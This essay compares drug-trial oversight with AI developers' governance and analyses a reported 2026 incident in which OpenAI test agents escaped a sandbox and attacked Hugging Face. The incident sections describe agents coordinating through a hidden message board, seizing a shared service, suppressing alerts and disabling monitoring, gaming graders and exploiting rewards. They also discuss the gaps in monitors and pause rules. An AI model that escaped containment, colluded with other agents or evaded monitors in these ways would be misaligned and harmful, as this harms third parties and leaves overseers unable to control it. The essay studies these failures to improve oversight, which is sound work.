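Most of the structures people recommend to AI developers come from aviation, nuclear power and finance, where there is a design or a contract to check the product against. Drug companies have no such design, because a chemist can draw every atom of a new compound and still be unable to deduce what it will do to a sick person, much as an AI researcher can look up every weight in a model without knowing how it will behave. The company has to give the compound to people to find out. Drug companies and their regulators have spent decades working out who should have discretion during that process and when that discretion should end.

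### Where discretion ends

In drug discovery, scientists largely decide for themselves which disease mechanism to pursue and which compounds to make or drop. Most of their ideas fail, but they fail in the laboratory.

Before a company tests a compound in people, it has to write a protocol that sets out who can take part, what dose they get, what staff will measure and how they will analyse the results. The doctors who run the trial can't change the protocol on their own. In the United States, a change generally needs approval from an ethics board, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), or both. If participants are in imminent danger, the company should act before getting approval.

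The procedures get stricter as more people are exposed to serious risks. The FDA's 2006 guidance, *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees*, says early trials generally don't need an independent committee to watch the results. It recommends one for any controlled trial that compares rates of death or serious illness.

Discretion therefore narrows when the first person takes the drug, usually years before the company can sell it. AI developers' published policies concentrate instead on release. The closest equivalent to the first human dose is probably the moment when a model can affect anything outside the experiment, for instance because it gets live tools during training or employees start using it. A developer that copied the drug industry would apply strict procedures from that point and leave researchers mostly alone before it.

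### A committee that advises

A *data monitoring committee* is a group of experts who review a trial's results as they come in and recommend whether to continue, change or stop it. Advisers to the US National Institutes of Health proposed such committees in 1967 because the people who designed or ran a trial might not judge its progress objectively.

The FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), still listed as a draft in July 2026, describes how these committees should work. The trial's sponsor, usually the drug company, normally appoints the members. Apart from their fee, they should have no ongoing financial relationship with the sponsor or its direct competitors, and people with strong views about the treatment are usually unsuitable. A written charter, which everyone accepts before the first look at the results, sets out what the committee will examine and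 what it can recommend. Only the committee and its statisticians see how the treatment groups compare, because a sponsor that knew which group was doing better might alter the trial to its own advantage.

An AI developer could copy this last feature fairly easily. If the people who train a model see every test result, they may tune the model to the tests, perhaps without meaning to. Trainers need quick feedback from evaluators, so they should still see some results, but a separate group could keep other tests back and use them only for decisions about internal use and release.

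A monitoring committee has limited formal power. US regulations require one only for certain emergency trials that enrol patients without their consent, and the sponsor can reject its recommendations. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also advises someone who can overrule it. The main differences are that a monitoring committee's members don't depend on the sponsor for their careers, and that the sponsor can't easily ignore them in private. The sponsor has to investigate a recommendation about serious harm as potentially reportable, and the FDA can ask for the committee's records after the trial.

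A committee that repeatedly checks unfinished results will also sometimes see a striking difference that is due only to chance, and may stop the trial because of it. If it looked five times at equal intervals and stopped whenever a result passed the usual 5% test, it would stop about 14% of trials of a drug that had no effect. Statisticians therefore set stricter limits for the early looks. An AI developer has the same problem if it tests one version of a model after another and releases the first that passes.

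These limits guide the committee but don't bind it. According to the trade magazine Applied Clinical Trials, the CHARM trials of candesartan, a heart drug, met the criterion for stopping at the fourth look, when deaths were 24% lower with the drug than with a placebo. The committee let the trials continue, and the final difference was 9%. When results point towards harm, the FDA considers it usually appropriate to require less proof before stopping. The standard for strong evidence is therefore set before anyone has seen the results, but whether to stop is left to the judgement of people who gain nothing from either decision.

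### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats that come too early. Patients with more of these beats die at about four times the rate of others. In the 1980s two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the beats very effectively, and doctors widely believed that the drugs must therefore save lives. DeMets and Friedman point out in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* that earlier trials of such drugs had not shown that they saved lives.

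Both drugs were already on sale. The FDA had approved flecainide in 1985 and encainide in 1986 for patients with life-threatening or troublesome rhythm disorders, according to the Pink Sheet, a trade newsletter. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) reports the manufacturers' estimate that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of them by April 1989.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether they and a third drug, moricizine, prevented deaths. A US government institute sponsored it, and the investigators planned to enrol 4,400 people who had recently had a heart attack and had few or no symptoms from their extra beats. Each patient first tried one or more of the drugs. Only patients whose extra beats fell by at least 80% went on to the main trial, where the investigators randomly gave them either the drug that had worked or a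 matching placebo. CAST therefore tested the theory very directly, because the drug had already suppressed extra beats in every patient who received it in the main trial.

The CAST investigators had designed the statistical analysis to detect a benefit. The trial's monitoring board met in March 1987, three months before the first patient enrolled, and added a limit for harm, which it called advisory. DeMets and Friedman write that the members did not expect to need it.

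| Date | Events on the drugs | Events on placebo | The board's recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1988 | 19 sudden deaths | 3 | None |
| April 1989 | 56 deaths (encainide and flecainide) | 22 | Stop both drugs |
| April 1991 | 12 sudden deaths in first two weeks (moricizine) | 3 | Continue |
| July 1991 | 15 sudden deaths in first two weeks (moricizine) | 3 | Stop moricizine |

In September 1988 the board had chosen to see the two groups under code names, so it did not know that the group with 19 deaths was taking the drugs. The groups were almost the same size, so if the drugs made no difference, the chance that at least 19 of the 22 deaths would fall in the drug group was about 0.04%. The board decided to stay blinded and meet again in six months, because the trial was about long-term use and 22 deaths were only about 5% of the number the board expected by the end.

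With hindsight that looks like a serious mistake, and the count had crossed the limit for harm. But clinics had not yet reported all their deaths, and the complete figures for that date, 22 against 10, did not cross the limit. Chance alone would produce such a difference about 2.5% of the time. The board would have been right to stop the trial in September, but its evidence would have seemed weaker within weeks.

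The staff who compiled the data each month saw the gap widen and alerted the sponsor in late January 1989. The board learned which group was which in March. It asked for a check of the treatment codes and a search for unreported deaths, and in April it recommended stopping encainide and flecainide. The sponsor heard the same day and the investigators the next. By the time of the recommendation, according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 7.7% of the patients on these drugs had died after an average of ten months, compared with 3.0% of those on placebo. Even with a good board, the recommendation came more than ten weeks after the alarm.

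Moricizine had seemed slightly better than placebo in the few patients who took it, so the board recommended continuing that part of the trial with a revised design. Among other changes, the investigators altered the enrolment rules and added a placebo group to the initial try-out. Everyone in the original try-out had taken a drug, so the board could not have detected early harm however carefully it read the results. In the revised trial, half of the patients started on placebo, and the comparison showed that moricizine was killing people within two weeks of their first dose. The final count for those two weeks was 17 deaths on moricizine and 3 on placebo.

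### Why experienced doctors missed it

Cardiologists who prescribed these drugs had plenty of practice and quick feedback, which usually help people learn, but the feedback was about heartbeats. A doctor could see the extra beats disappear from a patient's recording, but if the patient later died, she could not tell whether he would have lived without the drug. A doctor who treated 20 patients like those in CAST for ten months could expect about 1.5 deaths with the drugs and 0.6 without them, and no one could notice that difference from memory. Jeremy Ruskin, a cardiologist on the monitoring board, wrote that the trial had "challenged our preconceptions", as the Pink Sheet reported.

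Doctors had treated the extra beats as a *surrogate*, a measure that stands in for the outcome people care about. The extra beats did predict death, but changing a surrogate doesn't necessarily change the outcome. A damaged heart can both produce extra beats and kill the patient, and a drug that removes the beats may leave the damage unchanged while adding a new danger.

AI developers depend heavily on surrogates and can make the same mistake. Suppose models that talk about deceiving users are more likely to deceive them. A developer could train a model until it stops talking this way, but the tendency to deceive might remain. Something close to this happened in Hubinger and colleagues' experiment with planted faults, where safety training sometimes taught the model to hide its bad behaviour better. A score that predicted trouble well in earlier models may stop doing so once developers train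 models to improve it.

Philosophers disagree about what went wrong before CAST. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* describes two readings. The usual one, which it takes from Jeremy Howick, is that the case shows statistical evidence is better than reasoning from mechanisms. Bennett Holman instead sees a massive case of sponsorship bias, in which the industry's money shaped what doctors believed. Maloney gives Holman's reading some support by describing advertisements in medical journals that played down the drugs' tendency to cause dangerous heart rhythms.

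The two readings suggest different remedies. If the problem was reasoning from mechanisms, a developer needs better tests, and if it was money, the developer needs someone else to run them. CAST had both remedies, since it measured deaths directly and neither manufacturer sponsored it. The readings are also compatible, because a plausible theory is easier to sell and few people look for flaws in a theory that is making money.

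Other trials besides CAST have found that a treatment did harm. DeMets, Furberg and Friedman present nine trials with harmful treatments in *Introduction to Case Studies Showing Harmful Effects of the Intervention*, eight of which stopped early. They chose the trials as instructive examples, so the collection doesn't show how often a promising treatment turns out to be harmful.

### Watching the drug after release

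Even a large trial can miss a rare harm, just as 300 clean test runs can miss a rare fault in a model. Companies therefore have to keep looking for harms after a drug is released. In this work, called *pharmacovigilance*, staff look for *signals*. The *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* from the European Medicines Agency (EMA) defines a signal roughly as information suggesting a new link, likely enough to be worth checking, between a drug and an event. The bar is deliberately low because a signal only starts an investigation.

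Individual reports reveal some harms much more easily than others. The FDA observes that a single case can be enough when the event is distinctive, as with Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a rare and severe skin reaction. But many heart attacks in older patients would happen without the drug, so only a comparison between groups can show an excess. Individual reports would probably never have exposed the harm that CAST found.

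The same division applies to learned systems. A user who sees a chatbot bring up goblins for no reason can report it, and one report may be enough to start an inquiry. If a new version gives slightly worse medical advice, no single conversation will look unusual, so a developer would have to compare the two versions across many conversations.

EU law also makes one person responsible for this work. Every company licensed to sell a medicine must have a *qualified person for pharmacovigilance* permanently available. Slides from the Drug Information Association, a professional body, list what the company should give this person: documented responsibilities, access to all relevant information on risks and benefits, and enough authority to change the monitoring system. The qualified person should also have a say in plans for managing risks and in preparing regulatory action, but none of this authority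 extends to taking the drug off the market.

The arrangement still has advantages. The company can't leave the post empty when budgets are tight, and a regulator knows whom to ask. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is also a named individual, but Anthropic can rewrite the policy that creates the post. But the legal requirement protects the post more than the person in it, because a company that has to employ a qualified person may still prefer an agreeable one.

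### How far does the comparison hold?

*Certified Safe* (2024) takes the comparison with drugs much further. It urges serious consideration of approval regulation for frontier AI, in which a developer would need a regulator's permission to go ahead, as a drug company does. It lists several preparations that should come first, so it doesn't claim that a regulator could simply apply the FDA's methods to models now.

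One obstacle is that a model, unlike a drug, may change its behaviour because it is being tested. Patients and doctors may also change theirs, so in a well-run drug trial neither knows who is getting the placebo. Evaluators can't blind a model in the same way, because it has to read the test to take it. They can make tests look more like ordinary work, but this will help less if the model gets better at recognising tests. A clean result for a drug is therefore stronger evidence than an equally clean result for a model.

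Trials also take their participants from the people who will use the drug, though the match is imperfect. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a recent medical review, argues that doctors wrongly extended CAST's result to patients with kinds of heart disease the trial had not studied. But the investigators could at least say which patients they had studied. An AI developer has no comparable list of the tasks its customers will think of.

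For common, moderate harms, a developer can get closer to a real trial. It could randomly assign consenting users to the new or old version of a model, then have an independent committee compare the rates of bad advice or emotional dependence. This would measure outcomes directly, and the committee could set a limit for harm before the first user joined.

That method depends on harm arriving gradually. CAST's board could protect later patients because earlier ones had died, and the number of deaths stayed fairly small. If the danger is that a model helps someone start an epidemic, the developer has to prevent the first event. Developers therefore use capability thresholds as surrogates for harm, but nobody can run a trial like CAST to find out how well those thresholds predict it. Drug companies face the most similar problem in short trials, where results may arrive too late to help any of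 the participants. The FDA suggests building in pauses before each increase in dose. A developer could similarly pause before it gives a model each new kind of access, such as the internet or the company's own code.

The largest difference between drug and AI developers is probably the law. A monitoring committee can be advisory because a drug company needs the regulator's approval to sell anything, and would have to explain why it overruled the committee on a question of safety. An AI developer could appoint equally independent experts under an equally careful charter, but it might not have to explain to anyone why it rejected their advice.

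## What did the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026 show about structure?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of an environment meant to have no open internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards because the tests measured how well the models could hack, but nobody had told the agents to attack another company.

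People at OpenAI had several chances to stop the tests beforehand. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published that August, gives enough dates to follow most of their decisions but few of their reasons.

### From the first sighting to the breach

In May, during training runs, agents began leaving notes for each other on a shared internal service that supplied software packages. The notes grew into an improvised message board. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI does not say whether the team told anyone else or whether anyone considered stopping the runs.

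On 28 May OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, which describes an incident response plan and ways for employees to escalate concerns. So the company had a documented way to make such a report, but it is unclear whether the team considered what it had seen an incident.

A month later, on 27 June, a security monitoring tool raised an alert. The on-call responders correctly worked out much of what was happening. They traced the activity to ExploitGym, a hacking evaluation, and found that agents were using the package service both as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. They advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. The word "advised" suggests that someone else was responsible for the decision, but OpenAI doesn't say who.

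Late on 4 July the service failed under the volume of the agents' activity. Responders then discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. They opened a security incident, took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running by 6 July. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or what the agents' communication meant. The on-call responders had identified the board more than a week earlier.

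Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. By the next day agents had reached the internet again and started a new message board, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July, after another alert led responders to stop the evaluation and they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files.

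| Date | Who knew | What they did | Who could decide, and under which rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team | Not stated | Not stated |
| 27 June | On-call responders | Advised that the evaluation could continue | Not stated who received the advice |
| 5–6 July | Incident responders, but not their leaders, knew of the message board | Took the service offline and repaired it | Responders, who had opened a security incident |
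| 7 July | Not stated | Resumed cyber evaluations | Not stated |
| 19–20 July | Incident responders, then executives | Stopped the evaluation and contacted Hugging Face | Responders, with reports to executives |

The gap for 7 July seems the most important. An unnecessary stop would have wasted some time, but the restart gave the agents another opportunity a few days before the attack. Responders had closed the route the agents had used, but nobody seems to have asked why agents in a test were taking over a shared service.

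Accounts also differ on what OpenAI "knew". The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* uses that word to describe the company's position in late May, whereas OpenAI writes only that an internal team observed the activity. Both descriptions can be fair, but one team's knowledge was of little use to the company until it reached someone who understood it and could act.

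### What the investigations left out

The outside investigation can't fill these gaps. According to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. They received about 1,300 agent transcripts and spoke to staff, and their 91-page analysis covers the agents' conduct in detail. About 1,200 agents exchanged 70,000 messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. But the warnings of May and June, the repair of the service and the eventual response all fall outside that week, so the public depends almost entirely on OpenAI to learn how staff handled them.

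OpenAI's report concentrates on technical lessons. The company says it is separately reviewing its processes for responding to alignment incidents, and acknowledges that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, criticises the report for including none of the reasoning of OpenAI's employees. For anyone interested in the company's structure, this is the most serious omission. A few lines from 27 June explaining why the evaluation could continue would be more useful than most of the technical timeline. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, find the limits of the investigation more alarming than what it uncovered.

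Later findings suggest that even the timeline was incomplete. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026) carries a Reuters report about Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany. He found evidence that on 13 May agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts and used them to send oddly formatted files to the company's servers. Researchers who reviewed the evidence thought this looked like an attempt to find a way in, though they saw no sign that it had succeeded. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the events of 13 May, but its much milder account described an agent using an exposed credential to look for a file.

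Accounts also differ on who discovered the link. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened a lawsuit against OpenAI in November 2026, states that by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face informed it. According to OpenAI's report, its own alert came first and the company contacted Hugging Face. The difference bears on whether OpenAI's internal detection worked at all. Diane Vaughan could correct the accepted story of the Challenger launch because she had NASA's records, and the lawsuit may eventually bring out comparable records from OpenAI.

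### Was there too little centralisation?

OpenAI is centralising its incident response, which suggests that it accepts part of this explanation. By the end of June the relevant facts were spread across at least two groups. One team had seen the message board and the internet access, and the on-call responders had seen the board and the movement through the network. If the people handling the failure in July had received both reports, they would have known that agents had been coordinating for weeks, and the failure would have looked much less like a software problem.

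Passing the decision to someone more senior would not necessarily have helped. On 27 June the responders probably understood the activity better than anyone else in the company. Had they told an executive that a hacking test had set off a hacking alert, the executive might well have agreed to let it run. In July the matter did become a formal security incident, but the evaluations were running again two days later.

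So the incident is better evidence of poor integration, in Lawrence and Lorsch's sense, than of too little authority at the top. A conversation between the May team and the June responders could have helped as much as a new chain of command. Galbraith includes this kind of direct contact in his list of remedies.

Central authority also depends on knowing accurately what is running. The main model in the attack was a research model that only a few employees used. By 23 July staff had reported that all work with that family of models had stopped, but OpenAI then found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July. The order to stop everything took days to carry out fully, even with the whole company mobilised.

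### Behaviour that fitted no category

OpenAI's explanation is that agents' behaviour doesn't "always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". Much of the record supports this, because each response made sense for the category that people had in mind. In June, responders saw signs of hacking in a hacking evaluation, which is roughly where they would expect to see them. In July they saw a flaw in another company's software, so they blocked it and told the vendor. On 17 July OpenAI approached Hugging Face as a possible victim of the attack.

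Perrow treated the ability to define a situation as a form of power. The people at OpenAI who classified the activity as a test result or a software flaw largely determined what happened next, whether or not they had the formal authority to stop anything.

OpenAI found that the agents tried to deceive the automated graders, but it found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers, so concealment does not explain the failure either. A UN scientific panel, as summarised by Rosenbacke and colleagues, reached a similar view of the staff's mistake. Engineers saw unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

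This explanation is also convenient for OpenAI, because it makes the mistake sound almost unavoidable. A test without permission to use the internet had reached it, which is a security breach, and test agents had then seized control of a shared service. These events were reason enough to keep the evaluations switched off until somebody had explained them, even without a theory of misaligned AI. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), the attorney general also points out that OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

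The lawsuit also raises doubt about how new the behaviour was. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* (2026), a Vietnamese report relaying NBC News, says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times but had made only 27 cases public. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) adds that these are cases the company reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and that no court has ruled on the allegations.

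The number means little unless we know when staff recognised each case. If staff had recognised many of the cases before July, they had seen this kind of behaviour often enough to have a category for it. If OpenAI found most of the cases later by searching old records, the number instead shows how much its monitoring had missed.

### Pressure to keep the work running

Bonta, California's attorney general, offers a simpler explanation, blaming a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability" (L.A. Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). Senator Josh Hawley had made a similar charge in September, when he accused OpenAI of knowing that its agents had gone rogue and continuing the evaluations anyway, and demanded documents by 1 October (The Blaze, *As AI panic spreads, Josh Hawley launches federal investigation*,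 2026).

The decisions are compatible with this. The evaluation twice continued or soon resumed after serious signs of trouble. But people who honestly misread the signs would have made the same decisions. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" the signs, and the public evidence doesn't yet show which.

An upcoming product launch is also a less obvious motive here than it might seem. OpenAI didn't intend to release the research model that did most of the damage, although it did release GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part. The work that continued was safety testing, since OpenAI uses such evaluations to decide which safeguards a model needs, so someone who wanted the tests to resume could have had safety in mind. But researchers can be in a hurry without a launch date, and a manager who depends on the test results has a reason to hope that an alert is nothing serious.

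Later statements by OpenAI's leaders partly support Bonta. Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026) reports that after the incident Altman moved a quarter of the company's product engineers to security work, in what he called its first security sprint. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that having to think about safety, security and alignment was new and a big cultural change. Moving so many engineers suggests that security was understaffed before, but it doesn't show that anybody overrode a warning on 27 June to save time.

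On present evidence, misclassification explains more of the decisions than any other cause, and poor communication between teams helps explain why nobody corrected the error. Pressure may have made the reassuring classification more attractive. An investigator could test this by finding out whether on-call staff had ever stopped a large evaluation before, how their managers reacted, and who asked for the work to resume on 7 July. The L.A. Times reports that OpenAI has not answered detailed questions from Bonta's office about its security incidents. OpenAI says that it is cooperating and that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found.

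### What OpenAI changed

In its August report, OpenAI said it would add a protocol for misaligned behaviour to its AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The protocol will grade behaviour by severity and state which grades staff must escalate and what response each requires. OpenAI's examples include attempts to get round a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. The internal team saw both in May, and under such a protocol it would not have had to decide for itself whether they counted as an incident.

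OpenAI also promised to clarify decision rights by specifying who can pause or end an activity, isolate systems, notify outsiders who may have been harmed, and approve a return to normal. Specifying who approves a return to normal would fill the gap of 7 July, provided that OpenAI names someone who has to understand the cause before approving a restart. The August report did not say who would hold these rights.

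The centralised process will bring in specialists from alignment, safety, security and the teams that refine models after pretraining. This centralisation is fairly mild. OpenAI wants people with different knowledge to look at the same alert and to know in advance which of them is responsible. A security engineer may see a software flaw in an alert where an alignment researcher sees a model learning to cheat.

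During reinforcement learning, OpenAI will also set thresholds for when staff must contain a problem at once, correct it during the run, or deal with it before the next one. The timing matters because a problem left for the next run may become established in the meantime. When OpenAI reviewed the training of the research model, it found that agents had sometimes earned rewards for exploiting their environment, and that they did so more often as training went on.

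An agent that causes trouble in a way nobody has listed may still get a low severity grade or none. OpenAI's protocol also covers concerns that employees raise, so they can report something that merely looks wrong.

### Half an hour to clear an alert

The most concrete reform is a default to pause. OpenAI now uses automated monitors to read models' reasoning and actions, and it aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. The most severe alerts page people at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams then can't "conclusively determine" within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

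Under the new default, uncertainty is therefore a reason to pause, and whoever wants to continue must show that continuing is justified. Uncertainty had allowed the evaluation to keep running on 27 June.

A rough calculation shows why this makes sense. Suppose a pause costs C, continuing through a real breach costs H, and the probability that the alert is real is q. If pausing would prevent the breach, a pause is worthwhile whenever

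q × H > C, or q > C/H.

If pausing an evaluation wastes $50,000 and a breach would do $50 million of damage, the company should pause whenever the probability of a breach is above 0.1%. These amounts are illustrative, but half an hour's investigation will rarely persuade a reasonable person that the probability is below one in a thousand. Pausing a very large training run may cost hundreds of times more, so the case for pausing on a weak alert is less clear.

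On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised its alert at 12:03, and responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets and took full control of a machine inside OpenAI's own systems. A pause half an hour after the alert, at 12:33, would have come before both events.

However, the new rule might not have applied that day. OpenAI describes it as part of its monitoring of models' reasoning, but the alerts of 27 June and 19 July came from a conventional security tool. On a narrow reading, the rule would not cover those alerts, and staff would handle them as they had before.

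A subtler problem is that "false alert" is ambiguous. The June alert was accurate, and the responders knew it. But a security engineer who traces suspicious activity to an authorised hacking test may well call the alert a false positive, since there is no intruder. By that definition, the responders could have cleared the alert in ten minutes and let the evaluation continue. To prevent this, OpenAI would have to define an alert as false only if the activity didn't happen or stayed within the limits of the test.

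OpenAI says only that it expects the teams to pause work if problems are unresolved, although CyberScoop reported that the pause would be automatic. Someone senior could therefore still ask for another hour. OpenAI was also still building a way to end evaluations when nobody answers a page.

If severe alerts are frequent, people may also avoid the rule by grading them lower. Suppose there are 20 such alerts a week and staff can clear 80% of them in time. That leaves four pauses a week, and each paused team will have a reason to argue that the alert wasn't severe. The person who sets the grades should therefore not report to whoever runs the experiments.

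A rule about unresolved alerts also offers no protection if no alert arrives, because the clock starts only when a monitor raises one. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI would also need to treat an unexplained silence from its monitors as a reason to pause.

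### Anthropic's search of its own records

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that it found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had reached the internet from another company's test environment and got into the live systems of real organisations. Anadolu Agency reported in July that the evaluations involved went back to April. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during testing.

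These cases support OpenAI's claim that the underlying problem is common, but they don't excuse its decisions in May and June, because the escapes at other developers don't show how staff there responded to warnings.

Anthropic's search also shows how little an expert can achieve by reading a sample. If each of the four incidents filled a single transcript, someone who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had a chance of only about

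1 − (1 − 4/141,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.028, or 2.8%,

of coming across even one of them. A systematic search does much better, but somebody has to decide to run it, and Anthropic did so only after a competitor's accident had shown what to look for. The fourth incident suggests that even then its first search missed something. A developer could make such searches routine and repeat them over old records whenever anyone in the industry discovers a new kind of failure.

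When a developer tests its model in another company's environment, the developer knows the model, the other company knows the environment, and each may assume that the other has checked the internet connection. Someone at the developer therefore has to be responsible for the whole arrangement, including the parts bought from other companies.

In a post of 31 August, Anthropic said that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. A blanket halt is cruder than OpenAI's 30-minute rule, but it works without anyone having to interpret an alert correctly. However, a developer can't keep it up for long, because it needs cyber evaluations to find out what its next model could do to other people's systems.

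## What changes when AI systems do much of the developer's own work?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test, but developers also use agents in their ordinary work, to write code, run experiments, draft summaries and help train the next model. Organisation theory isn't well prepared for this, because it assumed that people do the work and that technology is what they work with. Perrow defined technology as what people do to a raw material. When a model does the work and the raw material is another model, the company's product is also its tool and part of its workforce.

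Perrow argued that supervisors in non-routine work should have discretion because they see the unusual cases, but this assumes that people do the work. If agents run 40 experiments overnight, the researcher who reads their summary may never see the unusual one. Letting whoever is closest to the work decide would then mean letting a learned system decide, and the developer doesn't know how far to trust its judgement.

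Weick's account of high-reliability organisations is similarly hard to apply to AI agents. He argued that leaders can trust people to act alone once long training has given them all the same assumptions. A developer also trains its agents, and thousands of copies of one model are more alike than the members of any ship's crew, but nobody can fully confirm which assumptions the training produced.

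The nearest precedent is probably the process plants Woodward studied, such as oil refineries, where equipment did much of the work. They had more levels of management than the other firms in her study and the fewest workers per first-line supervisor, so automation didn't remove the need for supervision. But people engineered that equipment and could usually predict what it would do.

### How much of the work do models do?

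In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3 AI "collaborates", doing large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

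By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, but none was at AL5, where a model would identify a problem, develop and test a solution, and put it into use without human involvement.

Claude can "lead" work without setting the direction of research. The term also covers a wide range of arrangements, since a human supervisor could check every step or only skim the result. How closely people supervise may matter more for a company's structure than the percentage.

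Anthropic derived the figures from its own internal records, such as Slack messages, and used its own models to make the ratings. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky.

Earlier that month, OpenAI claimed in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had reached an "automated research intern", a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention. The two companies' claims aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic estimates a share of all its research work and OpenAI describes the kind of task a system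 can complete.

In November, METR added some outside evidence after working with Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR attributed most of the recent doubling in Anthropic's pace of progress to AI. People remained in control and used models largely as research assistants.

Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

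Anthropic's staff reported a far larger effect. In informal polls and interviews, users of its most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Such answers are weak evidence. When Anthropic relied on an earlier staff survey, METR (2026) objected to the sample size and framing, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

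Still, a large gain for individuals is compatible with a much smaller one for the company. Suppose models make 90% of a project 12 times as fast, while the remaining 10%, which is human review, takes as long as before. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (0.1 + 0.9/12) ≈ 5.7.

Review used to take a tenth of the project's time and now takes more than half. Computer scientists call this pattern Amdahl's law. The Decoder's summary of Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that human code review had already become the bottleneck at the company by June 2026.

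In November, though, METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress in capabilities. We can't tell why from the rate of progress. Anthropic may have found quicker ways to review code, or code review may never have held back its models much. Staff may also have been reviewing each change less closely, which would be more worrying.

### How many people would it take to watch 30,000 agents?

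Anthropic said that in August about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on its most-used internal platform. For illustration, suppose each agent raises one alert per 1,000 hours and a person needs half an hour to deal with it. The number of reviewers who must be on duty at all times is

30,000 × (1/1,000) × 0.5 = 15.

A week has 168 hours, so if reviewers work 40 hours each, the company needs 15 × 168/40 = 63 of them. This number is proportional to both the number of agents and the alert rate, so doubling both quadruples it.

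| Agents | Hours per alert | Reviewers on duty | People on 40-hour weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 1,000 | 15 | 63 |
| 60,000 | 1,000 | 30 | 126 |
| 30,000 | 100 | 150 | 630 |
| 300,000 | 100 | 1,500 | 6,300 |

The alert rate is invented, but it is close to a real one. An online monitor checks every action by Anthropic's agents before it takes effect. In August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or at least 21,000. If 30,000 agents ran all month and made all those decisions, that is roughly one block per 1,000 agent-hours.

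Fifteen reviewers is a minimum, because the calculation leaves them no spare time and assumes that alerts arrive evenly. Alerts are likely to arrive in bursts, since copies of one model in the same environment will often find the same way round a restriction. If each of the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face had raised one alert, 15 reviewers would have needed more than 23 hours to review them. The likelihood of bursts makes OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts more sensible, because a pause can take effect before anyone has cleared the queue.

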